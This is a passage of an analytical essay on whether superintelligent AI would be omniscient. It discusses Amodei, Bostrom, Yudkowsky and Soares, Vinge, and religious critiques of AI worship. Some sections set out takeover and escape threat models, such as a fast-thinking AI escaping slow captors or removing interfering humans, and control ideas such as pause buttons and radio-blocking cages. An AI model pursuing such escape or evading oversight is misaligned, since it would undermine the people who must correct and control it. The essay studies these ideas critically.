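Amodei has as much commercial interest in AI as Altman does. But *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about how well things could go, spends several pages on what a brilliant machine could not do. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks extra intelligence helps little when a task is limited by something else, just as an air force short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and he dislikes hearing people discuss technological goals in religious terms.

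His list, which he calls a guess, has five entries.

The speed of the outside world limits how quickly a machine can get results. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one finishes. If a cure needs five years of thinking and five years of waiting for experiments, a machine that thinks 100 times faster would cut the thinking to about 18 days, but the cure would still take more than five years.

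Amodei says a lack of data can limit even a superintelligence. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He says a superintelligence might do little better, except by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner.

*Intrinsic complexity* limits how far ahead a chaotic system, such as three bodies pulling on one another by gravity, can be forecast, because small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, it grows about a thousandfold in ten days. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately therefore extends the forecast by only ten days, and measuring it a million times more accurately extends it by only twenty. Amodei suspects that economies behave somewhat like this too, though he reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's reply that companies such as Walmart may already have enough centralized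 knowledge to understand consumers.

Humans constrain what an AI can do. A well-behaved AI would not do things that require breaking laws or hurting people. Other things, such as clinical trials, are legal but slow. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fear held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.

Physical laws prevent anything from traveling faster than light and set a minimum energy for erasing a bit. Amodei treats this minimum as a limit on how much computing fits into a given space. Tipler started from a similar energy requirement and looked for a universe that could meet it forever.

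Of the limits Amodei describes, missing data and chaos matter most for omniscience, because they leave a mind ignorant however well it reasons. Slow experiments and cautious regulators only delay what it can learn. Amodei says many of these limits should loosen with time, since a clever machine can design faster experiments or better instruments, but he treats physical law as absolute.

Despite this list, he is optimistic. He thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new technique, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that enough talented researchers could find such techniques ten times faster. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. More intelligence, still far short of omniscience, might well have helped them find this use sooner with the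 information they already had.

Amodei's later essay on the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his description of powerful AI word for word, and in September 2026 he wrote again that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he has become more worried about speed. In a note to the 2024 essay, he expected AI to help build better AI, though with less effect than readers might imagine. By November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he was saying that AI was passing humans "in domain after domain", and he wanted legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people setting the pace. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it puts a new frontier model to work on the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

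The worry about speed is compatible with the list. Most of his examples of delay involve cells, patients or governments. AI research happens largely on computers, where there are fewer of these to wait for.

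## Risk arguments and how much knowledge they give the machine

People worried about AI that builds better AI long before Amodei asked for speed limits. I. J. Good described the process in 1965, and the best-known warnings about superintelligence still begin with it. Their arguments mostly depend on a machine being better than humans at planning, inventing and persuading, although critics often interpret them as being about a machine that knows everything.

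### From Good to "everyone dies"

Good expected machines that each design a better one to produce an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) quotes this condition and complains that Good did not pursue the disturbing consequences.

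Good was more hopeful than most people who now cite him. He wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, though in 1959 he had said that such machines might bring either utopia or extermination. He was also an agnostic who, according to a Gizmodo article, gave God's existence a small positive probability so that new evidence could still change his mind.

Vinge expected each generation of machines to arrive sooner than the last. Suppose that the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before:

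1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years

An intelligence explosion has to slow down somewhere. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, which seems to produce an infinite mind, but after 55 halvings a redesign would have to take less than a billionth of a second. Even while the explosion lasts, it improves the machine's thinking without supplying facts that nobody has observed. How fast it would go is unclear. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, begins *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph and ends by calling the subject an open problem.

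In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, Bostrom (2009) starts from the fact that humans run the planet because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth. We have no reason to think those brains are near the top of the scale. In the book, as quoted in organism.earth's collection of Bostrom quotations, he writes that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization".

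None of the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes has to be omniscient. As Sotala summarizes them in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a *speed* superintelligence thinks like us but faster, a *collective* one consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing system, and a *quality* one is smarter in the way we are smarter than other animals. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks each could eventually produce the others.

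Bostrom's warning also depends on the machine's goals. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, and that money, raw materials and staying switched on would help with nearly all of them. A machine with a goal we find pointless might therefore compete with us for everything we need.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute, argue that everyone will die if any group, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, a thesis quoted in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*. They argue that nobody can make sure modern AI systems have the intended goals, because engineers train these systems instead of writing out their goals line by line. In their view, a much smarter machine with even slightly wrong goals would pursue them, and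 would remove us if we interfered.

They attribute much of the machine's advantage to speed. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, notes that a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row, a billion switches a second can do the work of a million spikes a second, which is 10,000 times the human rate.

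A machine that thinks fast enough could also escape without knowing everything about its captors. Vinge asks you to imagine being locked in your house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. While they took an hour for lunch, you would have more than a century to work on a way out.

### Relative efficiency

A machine can beat us without knowing everything, but people who argue this still need to explain how much it would know. Yudkowsky answers with relative efficiency, which the supplement's *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* divides into two kinds. Alice is *epistemically* efficient relative to Bob if he cannot predict how her forecasts are wrong, and *instrumentally* efficient if he cannot predict how her plans fall short. Her forecasts and plans may still be imperfect. She can be efficient in either sense in one domain but not in another.

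The standard example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. The sun has roughly 10^57 of them, and a superintelligence could not be expected to know the exact figure. Its estimate would be off, perhaps by a great many atoms. But we should not expect to know beforehand that it would guess 10 percent too high. Any reason we had for expecting this would be available to the machine too, and it could lower its estimate accordingly. For a numerical estimate, one way to write the condition is

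E(true value − machine's estimate | what we know) = 0

Here E is the average we should expect, given what we know. Individual errors can be huge, but they can't be biased in a direction we can predict.

According to one short argument, a superintelligence would not make errors that humans could predict in any domain. It would predict its own errors better than humans could and correct any bias it knew about, so it would already have corrected any error that humans could predict.

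The argument holds as long as the humans and the machine have the same evidence. You know whether there is a coin in your left pocket. A machine without that information might put the chance at 50 percent, and you could say whether that was too high or too low. To be efficient relative to every person on every subject, the machine would have to know whatever each of us privately knows, which is a large part of restricted omniscience. The example of share prices supports a more modest reading, that nobody could out-reason the machine from evidence they share with it.

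Suppose your uncle buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he likes *Super Mario Bros.* The sellers know about the game too. If they didn't, the first fund to find out would buy shares, pushing up the price until the information no longer offered a profit. The price may still turn out next month to have been badly wrong, but your uncle can't tell whether it is too high or too low. People can sometimes predict price changes, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention friends who made money by foreseeing how markets would react to the COVID lockdowns.

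Markets are a model of superintelligence only for forecasts. Nobody can pay a stock market to design a nuclear reactor and trust that no engineer could improve the design. Yudkowsky also rejects the popular suggestion that corporations are already superintelligences. A company's share price often jumps when it fires a bad chief executive, because investors had seen the mistake for years but had no way to profit by correcting it.

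Chess is the usual model for a superintelligence's plans. If Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, makes a move that looks like a blunder, you look for what you have missed. He is efficient relative to you, though not relative to Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human. Film villains who are supposed to be clever rarely plan this well. Yudkowsky and Soares criticize the example of Ultron, a robot who tries to end humanity by lifting a city into the air and dropping it. They say that when they asked GPT-4o for better plans in December 2024, it listed many.

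Stockfish does not quite meet the standard. Its rating is about 3700, more than 800 points above the human record, yet *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that can do nothing. A beginner can see the game is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as winning until its search reaches the rule that ends the game after fifty moves without progress. A commenter there explains that such positions are rare, and that detecting them has not added enough strength to justify the extra code.

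This supports an objection that a reader raised on the discussion page of Yudkowsky's original entry on efficiency. The reader wrote that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on the concept, because efficiency means being smarter in every way and most arguments need only a machine that is smarter in some ways. The reader added that the safety problem doesn't change much when the last human advantage disappears. The respondent agreed that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires, but defended the concept as a quick answer to people who imagine an AI overlooking something that occurs to them in five minutes.

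I think the objector is right about this.

 Stockfish has a blind spot that beginners can see, and it still beats everyone.

### The Omni Test

Yudkowsky does imagine an all-knowing machine in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, where he asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew all facts and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. If the program would then do something terrible, he argues, they have written one that in some sense wants to hurt them and lacks only the means, and he would treat that as a bug.

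He compares this to a rocket. If NASA engineers found that their software would blow up the engines whenever four planets lined up, they would conclude that the code was handling some general case wrongly and fix it, even if the next alignment was a century away.

The test counts against any plan that relies on the machine's weakness. For example, a plan for programmers to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button works only if the gains come slowly enough for a person to react. Yudkowsky would rather have the AI detect a new ability itself and stop until someone approves its use. He also favors letting an AI act only on kinds of plans that people have approved, so that suddenly gaining many new options would not change what it does until they approve more. Designers might then use estimates of the machine's real powers to add a second line of defense, such as a metal cage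 that blocks radio signals in case the computer tries to send messages after all.

Yudkowsky uses omniscience as a stress test, like the weight engineers put on a bridge before it opens, and isn't forecasting that any AI will have it. Engineers can load a bridge, and planets do eventually line up, but it is less obvious what anyone learns from testing against omniscience, which could never occur.

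Cryptography offers a better comparison. The one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message and never reused, keeps the content secret even from an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. No such eavesdropper exists, but the proof is useful because users of the cipher don't have to guess how fast computers will become. Most everyday encryption would fail against this eavesdropper, and people sensibly use it anyway. The failure means that their secrets depend on a guess about computing power, which they can keep checking. An AI that fails the Omni Test likewise depends on some guess about what it will never learn or be able to do. Yudkowsky's stricter rule, that every failure is a bug, is a choice about how much to trust such guesses.

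If omniscience turned out to be contradictory, the question of what an omniscient AI would do might have no answer. Designers can still use a narrower version of the test by asking whether the AI would stay safe if it learned a particular fact, such as the administrator's password, or a few facts together.

A more practical weakness is that omniscience is not always the worst case. A well-meaning medical AI that knew everything would never prescribe the wrong drug, but the same AI with ordinary knowledge might. The Omni Test is designed to find harm that an AI would do if it knew more, so accidents caused by ignorance need other tests.

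On the discussion page for this idea, a reader asked whether an AI made of many parts must stay safe even if one part became omniscient and the others did not. That seemed very ambitious to him, since he didn't expect large gaps between the parts to go unnoticed. The reply was yes, because a good design would detect one part pulling ahead and limit it or shut down.

### Three frames of a falling apple

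Elsewhere Yudkowsky's rhetoric goes further than his definition. In the best-known case, *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. It might even guess the theory from one frame, he added, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

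The claim is the moral of a story. In a world where the average person is about as bright as our top students, stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth, sending one bit per second. After 4,194,304 bits, they stop for ten years. People work out that the bits form a picture of a world with five dimensions of space. As more pictures arrive, they infer that world's physics, and then the psychology of the slow creatures sending them. Eventually they trick the creatures and escape into their world. The humans in the story are meant to represent an AI, and the slow creatures are meant to represent us.

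The mathematics behind this is respectable. In Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of learning, a theory that takes L bits to write as a computer program starts with a probability of roughly 2^−L. One bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so about L bits might be enough to make the right theory the most probable one. A single photograph contains millions of bits. Yudkowsky notes that a bit provides no information about a quantity it doesn't correlate with, and that the method would require infinite computing power.

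The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argues that the bits in the apple video are mostly useless. Two apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes each one billions of times harder. The video shows both falling at the same rate and not moving toward each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Either theory is simpler than a planet-sized mass somewhere out of view. Physicists distinguished Einstein's theory from Newton's by observing the orbit of Mercury and starlight passing near the sun, neither of which appears in a video of falling apples.

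Titotal illustrates the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without using Newtonian gravity or general relativity. A superintelligence that inferred general relativity from them would be wrong about the world they came from.

Yudkowsky hedged by saying that general relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" but would be under direct consideration. If he meant only that the theory would be somewhere on the machine's list, the claim is nearly trivial, because a Solomonoff learner has every computable theory on its list before it sees any data. If he meant that three frames would give the machine good reason to take the theory seriously, titotal's objections are hard to answer. Relative efficiency implies that we could not draw better conclusions from the frames than the machine does, but the best conclusion may be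 that the frames don't settle much. It therefore doesn't support the dramatic version of the claim or the choice of three frames.

Little of the warning about AI depends on this claim, since a real AI could read a physics textbook, and titotal agrees that no real system would have so little data. But the claim encourages readers to think that enough intelligence can replace observation. The same essay says that not even a superintelligence would come close to making full use of its senses. Yudkowsky then partly retracts this, explaining that he doesn't trust himself to set limits on such a mind, though he would bet on this limit.

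### The smarter player's next move

Vinge came close to the view that if we can't set limits on a smarter mind, we can't say anything about it. After an editor told him that nobody could write a convincing story about a superhumanly intelligent hero, he concluded that once such minds exist, the world "will pass beyond our understanding".

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates the argument for unpredictability with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you always knew, without a computer's help, where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. So if Deep Blue plays better than you can, you can't always predict its moves, and neither could its programmers. You may still foresee many individual moves, such as an obvious recapture. The principle doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, because everyone can learn to play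 it perfectly.

Yet the programmers knew that Deep Blue would try to win, and the better it became, the surer they could be that it would succeed. *Vingean uncertainty*, named after Vinge, is this combination of growing doubt about the moves and growing confidence about the result. The entry illustrates it with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5 percent chance. RandomBlue picks a move at random using your percentages. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and would bet money that you can beat RandomBlue.

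These beliefs are compatible only because you can't calculate where every possible sequence of moves leads. An omniscient spectator could calculate this, so they would have no such uncertainty.

Religious people have long talked about God in a similar way, saying that they can't foresee what God will do but trust that it will turn out well. Vinge ends his essay by agreeing with the physicist Freeman Dyson that a mind grown too vast for us to understand has become God. Some secular critics consider such remarks disguised religion.

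The likeness has limits. No created mind is supposed to be able to comprehend God, whereas Deep Blue is unpredictable only to weaker players, and a stronger program can find its mistakes. Its programmers understood how it chose its moves, though they couldn't do the calculations in their heads. The believer is confident because he believes God is good, while the chess player is confident because he knows the machine's goal and has watched it win.

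The confidence is harder to justify without a record of wins. If every apparent mistake a machine makes counts as hidden brilliance, no mistake could ever show that it is less clever than we thought. Some theologians answer the problem of evil similarly, saying that God may have reasons we can't see. The philosopher John Danaher has used this parallel to criticize warnings about AIs that hide their hostility. We can check whether Stockfish's apparent mistake was really a good move by playing on, but nobody can yet do that with a machine that is efficient relative to all of humanity.

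Not knowing the machine's goal is less of an obstacle. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of finding a huge alien device full of superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry power efficiently, and that something intelligent designed them, without knowing what the power was for.

### What the 2025 book says the machine knows

Critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have accused it of making machines all-knowing and all-powerful, a complaint older than the book. The Foresight Institute's *Visualizing the cosmic all* compares worries about superintelligence to the science fiction novel *Galactic Patrol* and its sequels. In the series, a race of superior minds foresees, five years ahead, that a kitten will jump onto a man's lap at the barber's and make the razor slip. Foresight that detailed would be Laplacean knowledge. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger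 and Johnson, 2023) says that people often tacitly assume a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded, and argues that chaos limits what a superintelligence could predict.

The charge that the book treats superintelligence as omniscient is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "more advanced" does not mean "omniscient", and that even a full superintelligence probably couldn't calculate the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the sun. They put the upper limit of machine intelligence at what is physically possible. According to *Resources for Chapter 6*, also from the supplement, the book itself addresses the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics.

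Risk arguments also don't need to assume omniscience to place the machine far above us. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* imagines an AI that does the work of ten trillion bright, conscientious people, each running at 100 times human speed. It would be ignorant of many things but would still outclass any government. Sotala argues more generally that the existence of real limits on prediction doesn't show that humans are anywhere near them.

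*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that the authors define intelligence as predicting *and* steering the world, so that anything intelligent enough is in control by definition. The review points out that Google Maps can predict your commute but can't clear the traffic. It adds that markets and societies are hard to predict no matter how much computing power is used, and accuses the authors of assuming that intelligence brings "omnipotent control".

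Yudkowsky and Soares never claim omnipotence, and a player can win without predicting everything, as Carlsen does without knowing his opponent's next ten moves. But the review points to a real gap, because the argument needs more than relative efficiency. Skill settles a chess game and has no effect on a coin toss, and a struggle over the future of a society could fall anywhere in between. Starting resources matter too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Carlsen could give most people a rook and still win, and a chess engine has beaten a top grandmaster after starting two pawns down. But if Carlsen gave up everything except his king and a pawn, he would probably lose to a decent club player, even though that player could not have found him a better move.

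## Religious believers and religious critics of godlike AI

A few small groups propose to worship superintelligence, unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop its development, and Amodei, who wants to put it to work. Most established religions have long objected to worshipping things people have made.

### Churches of the machine

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google, set up a church called Way of the Future in 2015. It became publicly known two years later, when *Wired* reported on documents that dedicated it to "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" (Axios, *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down*, 2021). The group hoped its deity would improve society (Solon, *Deus ex machina*, 2017).

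Levandowski's theology was modest at first. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein quotes him as telling *Wired* that by a god he meant something "a billion times smarter than the smartest human", not a being that makes lightning or causes hurricanes. He asked what else anyone would call it. It could also be called a superintelligence, which need not be omniscient.

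The church dissolved at the end of 2020, and the news came out the following February. By then a court had sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from Google, and President Trump had pardoned him. He gave the church's money, $175,172 according to The Independent, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund.

In November 2023 Levandowski announced that the church was back. He told a Bloomberg program that a "couple thousand people" were joining him. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) repeated the figure the next month, but it seems to come only from him. He also described the objects of worship more boldly than before, as things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and might guide us as God would. Taken literally, this is total omniscience. Epstein quotes no argument for it, and a billion times human intelligence would not produce it, for the reasons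 that applied to Kurzweil. Levandowski may have been thinking of cameras and phones, which are nearly everywhere, but even a network of those would not show how much rice is in a cupboard unless there was a camera inside.

Fokus' *Anden i maskinen* (2026) lists two later groups, Theta Noir and the Church of Molt, alongside Way of the Future as new religious movements that worship AI as a god. AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks, seem to have started the Church of Molt themselves. Hyde's *Prophet bots* (2026) describes how it appeared on Moltbook, a social network for such agents that opened at the end of January 2026 and let humans watch but not post. Within four days Moltbook had 1.5 million registered accounts and more than 2.3 million comments. The church's religion is called Crustafarianism, and its website has a picture of a lobster floating through space.

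These figures count accounts on the whole network, not members of the church, and one person can run many agents. The agents learned to write from human text, which includes a great deal of scripture, so they can produce more of it whether or not they believe it. The image of shedding a shell also implies a being that is still growing and therefore not yet omniscient.

Some believers fit technology into a religion they already have. Lincoln Cannon, whom Epstein calls the leading theologian of Mormon Transhumanism, says the resurrection of the dead and the technological singularity are "the same thing" in his mind. When Epstein compared him to Kurzweil, Cannon objected that Kurzweil would say God doesn't exist *yet*. If God already exists, the religion can be true without anyone building an omniscient machine.

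An AI would only have to appear omniscient for Musk's prediction that people will worship AI to come true, or for a church to have a much larger congregation than Levandowski's.

### Knowledge that belongs to a maker

Moses Maimonides (1138–1204), the Jewish philosopher and jurist, used a clock in *The Guide for the Perplexed* to explain how a creator's knowledge differs from everyone else's. A craftsman builds a device in which running water moves weights to mark the hours. He knows each movement before it happens, because the movements follow from his design. Anyone else has to watch, and learns something new each time a weight moves. If the clock never stopped, the watcher would never finish learning. Maimonides thought that God knows the world as the craftsman knows the clock. In his legal code he added that God knows everything else by knowing himself, and Aquinas later held a similar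 view.

An AI is an observer, since it has to learn about a world that existed before it. This is a good reason to deny that a machine could know things in the way God is supposed to, but a weaker reason to deny that it could know a great deal. A clever observer might see a few movements, work out the mechanism and predict the rest. Those predictions could still be wrong, because the mechanism's rule might change, as the rule of Babbage's engine did after a hundred million steps.

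Making a thing does not guarantee that you know more than it does. Kuznetsov (2026), in *Divine Omniscience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1964 about a checkers program that had learned to outplay its own programmer. Wiener thought this raised a religious question, since in Jewish and Christian tradition the creator is superior to the creation. He found a partial exception in the Book of Job, where God makes a bet with Satan, one of his own creatures, and the contest seems to be real. Human inventions can beat their makers at checkers and much else, so the fact that people made a machine does not limit what it can find out.

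Islam reserves knowledge of *al-ghayb*, the unseen, for God. According to the Qur'an, God alone holds the keys to it, and no leaf falls without his knowledge. Another verse lists matters that God knows, including what is in the womb, and adds that no one knows what they will earn tomorrow. Ultrasound appears to conflict with this verse because it lets doctors see into the womb. A common answer is that the doctor has read a sign, and that knowledge gained through signs and instruments is not the kind the verse reserves for God. The same answer would cover an AI that forecast a person's earnings from bank records, even if it were usually right. Because the answer distinguishes how God knows from how humans know, better forecasts cannot undermine the claim that God alone knows the unseen.

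Kuznetsov instead argues that a machine has *scientia* without *sapientia*, or information without wisdom, whereas God's knowledge is personal and loving. He worries that the detailed profiles companies build from people's data imitate God's knowledge of each person without its benevolence. This is a fair account of what a machine would need in order to deserve worship, but it has little bearing on omniscience. By the usual definition, a mind that knew every truth and loved nobody would still be omniscient. Kuznetsov also concedes too much when he speaks of AI's "near-omniscient grasp of data", because a profile that usually predicts a person's next purchase helps companies sell to that person but is nowhere near omniscient.

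Kuznetsov also contrasts the opacity of AI, whose decisions even its builders often can't explain, with "divine transparency". This is an odd contrast for a theologian to draw, because classical doctrine holds that no created mind can comprehend God. Kuznetsov himself writes that divine knowledge includes mystery, so opacity can't be an argument against AI's divinity unless it is also an argument against God's.

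In *The algorithm and the almighty*, Madero (2025) asks what distinguishes God's omniscience from an algorithm's foreknowledge if AI can predict what people will do with high precision. She suggests that philosophers of religion might put less weight on factual prediction and more on moral understanding or God's relationship with people. She also thinks that accurate prediction challenges the idea of radical human freedom.

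The retreat looks premature. Suppose a system predicts each of your choices with 99 percent accuracy, you make ten choices a day, and its errors are independent. The chance that it gets a whole week right is 0.99^70, or just under half. Over thirty days, the chance falls to about 5 percent. A God who knows everyone's choices is right about all of them. Boethius and Aquinas would add that God, unlike the system, does not forecast. As for freedom, people were predictable before computers, and you can still order tea even if your friends know that you will order coffee.

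### Idolatry

*Antiqua et nova* (2025), which two Vatican departments issued with Pope Francis's approval, includes a short passage on people who turn to AI for meaning. It calls putting a human artifact in God's place idolatry. It also says AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Psalms, which have mouths but do not speak, because AI speaks, or at least gives the illusion of speaking.

In a story from the Talmud, a rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira talks to the man, who doesn't answer, so Zeira concludes that he is artificial and tells him to return to dust. A chatbot would have passed this test because it can answer. Later Jewish legends called an artificial man like Rava's a golem.

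The Vatican argues that AI is only a "pale reflection of humanity". People design it, wrote most of what it learned from, and keep it running. It is also fallible. Anyone who worships it is therefore indirectly worshipping humanity, and becomes enslaved to a human product. By this argument, the couple of thousand followers of Levandowski's Way of the Future would have been praying to a compressed version of what people had put on the internet.

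Some of this criticism depends on how good the technology is. AI might become less fallible, and a machine that made its own observations would reflect humanity less. But the central argument does not depend on the machine's ignorance. It draws on a passage in the Book of Wisdom that says an idol-maker is better than his idol because he has life and it never did. If that is right, a machine that knew everything would still be an idol, and worshipping it would be just as wrong. People who reject the premise that only God deserves worship will not be persuaded, but they can't refute the argument by pointing to a more capable machine.

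The Vatican says that the fear of AI as an existential risk "demands serious attention", though it considers deliberate misuse by people the more pressing danger. Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject with more authority in May 2026, when he made AI the theme of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*.

Most people who use AI ask it questions and follow its suggestions, but do not pray to it. Whether this can be idolatry depends on what idolatry is. Maimonides wrote that idolatry began in the time of Enosh, Adam's grandson, when people reasoned that God had set the stars on high as his ministers and would want them honored, as a king wants his officials honored. At first, nobody believed that a star was God. Over generations, the honors became habitual, false prophets issued instructions on the stars' behalf, and most people forgot that there was a God behind the stars.

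On this account, idolatry starts with misplaced deference, well before anyone believes the object is omniscient. But deference alone can't be enough, or every patient who follows a doctor's advice would be an idolater. The patient trusts the doctor about medicine, could explain why, and would stop if the treatment kept failing. The critics have in mind something closer to asking a machine what your life is for and accepting the answer because it came from the machine. Whether a machine could earn trust as a moral authority is a separate question.

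### The Tri-Opti argument

Barta (2023), a theologically minded writer, uses the comparison with God to argue that a godlike machine is impossible. *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence* starts from the problem of evil. A God who knows everything would know about every evil, one who is all-powerful could prevent it, and one who is perfectly good would want to. Because there is evil, the philosopher J. L. Mackie concluded in 1955 that a God with all three attributes cannot exist.

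Barta replaces "omni-", meaning all, with "opti-", meaning as much as possible. A godlike superintelligence would have to be as capable, as knowledgeable and as well aligned as a physical thing can be, where "aligned" means that its goals are the ones we want it to have. He then borrows an idea from engineering. A design is on the *Pareto frontier* if nobody can improve one of its qualities without making another worse. A car can't usually have both the most powerful engine that would fit and the lowest possible fuel consumption. The argument runs roughly as follows:

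1. A godlike superintelligence would have the highest possible capability, knowledge and alignment, all at once.
2. In physical systems, the design that is best in one respect is seldom the best in another.
3. So at the frontier, some gain in capability or knowledge probably costs some alignment.
4. If so, no machine can have all three at their highest, and a godlike superintelligence cannot exist.

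Barta thinks theologians can escape Mackie's version because metaphysics lets them redescribe God, but the laws of physics don't give engineers that freedom.

The analogy is weaker than it seems because Mackie could start from the plain fact that evil exists, while Barta has no corresponding fact about superintelligence and has to argue that a tradeoff exists. His first argument is that tradeoffs are the normal case, so anyone who denies one bears the burden of proof. That is reasonable for two qualities picked at random, but knowledge can improve conduct. For example, a well-meaning nurse becomes safer after learning that a patient is allergic to penicillin.

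His second kind of support is a set of scenarios, any one of which would be enough. In one, observing the last discoverable particle takes so much energy that it destroys the observer. But a machine destroyed this way would not know the result, so the scenario shows a limit on knowledge rather than a conflict between knowledge and goodness. In another, the machine learns that there are no moral truths and gives up on morality. But many philosophers who believe there are no moral truths still treat their children kindly. Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal also counts against this scenario, because it implies that a machine could learn a great deal without changing its goals. In a third scenario, power corrupts the machine, and in a fourth, competition crowds out its good behavior.

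Barta says that all of these scenarios deserve some credence because nobody can strictly disprove them. That credence may be very small. If the four scenarios were independent and each had a 1 percent chance of being true, the chance that at least one was true would be just under 4 percent.

He gives a better example only in an aside about surveillance and freedom. A machine would have to watch you constantly to learn every private fact about you. A good machine might decline to, and would then know less than it could have. This conflict between goodness and knowledge seems real, but it arises only for knowers who have to gather their information, unlike Aquinas's God, who knows you by knowing himself.

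The tradeoff may exist, but it implies less than Barta suggests. Suppose engineers could build only two machines, one scoring 100 for knowledge and 90 for alignment, the other 99 and 100. A "Tri-Opti" machine would be impossible because neither has the top score in both, but the second would still be excellent. Barta compares his result to chemical separation, which never achieves 100 percent purity, yet chipmakers manage very well with silicon that is more than 99.9999999 percent pure. For the result to be worrying, Barta would need to show that the loss of alignment is large, and his argument gives no indication of its size.

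Engineers can also still use a response that Barta rules out for them. Nagasawa, whom Barta cites for the claim that divine attributes may conflict, settles for the best consistent combination of them, and an engineer can do the same. Some physically possible design might well be godlike by that definition, though how good the best combination would be is still unknown.

### Whether people see AI as godlike

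Theologians who warn of idolatry assume that people are tempted by it. In *"Blessed by the algorithm"* (2020), the anthropologist Beth Singler looked for evidence of this in Twitter posts that used that phrase. People wrote it when a platform showed them something they liked, when their work suddenly reached a large audience, or when an app sent them a good job. Singler reads the posts as signs that people think about AI in religious ways even when they consider themselves secular.

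Her study is interpretive and has no effect size. She selected posts that contained the phrase, so they can't show how common the attitude is, and many of the writers were presumably joking. The phrase also credits the algorithm with giving out luck, and people can feel blessed by something that has no knowledge of them, as lottery winners do.

Nicolas Spatola and Karolina Urbanska ran two experiments for *God-like robots* (2020). In the first, participants rated their positive and negative attitudes toward AI, robots, divine beings, humans and natural objects. A statistical method that groups similar ratings put AI and robots with the divine beings, and humans with the natural objects. In the second experiment, a word flashed on a screen too briefly for participants to notice, and they then decided whether a string of letters was a real word. They recognized religious words faster than neutral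 ones when the flashed word was about gods or artificial beings.

The second result suggests that people associate AI with religion, but people can associate two things without confusing them. Seeing the word "doctor", for example, speeds up recognition of "nurse". The first result could mean only that people feel a similar mixture of hope and fear about God and about AI. Neither task measured whether AI seems omniscient, because participants were not asked what they thought an AI knows.

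The largest of these projects is evidence against the idea that people mistake AI for God. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2023), Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright reported eight experiments with 2,462 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterward. Participants reminded of God were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations and relied less on human ones, in decisions ranging from food and entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures. The researchers found a similar pattern in data on the use of robo-advisors, programs that manage investments, from 53,563 people in 21 countries. The robo-advisor finding is only a correlation, and religious and less religious people differ in many ways that could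 affect how they invest.

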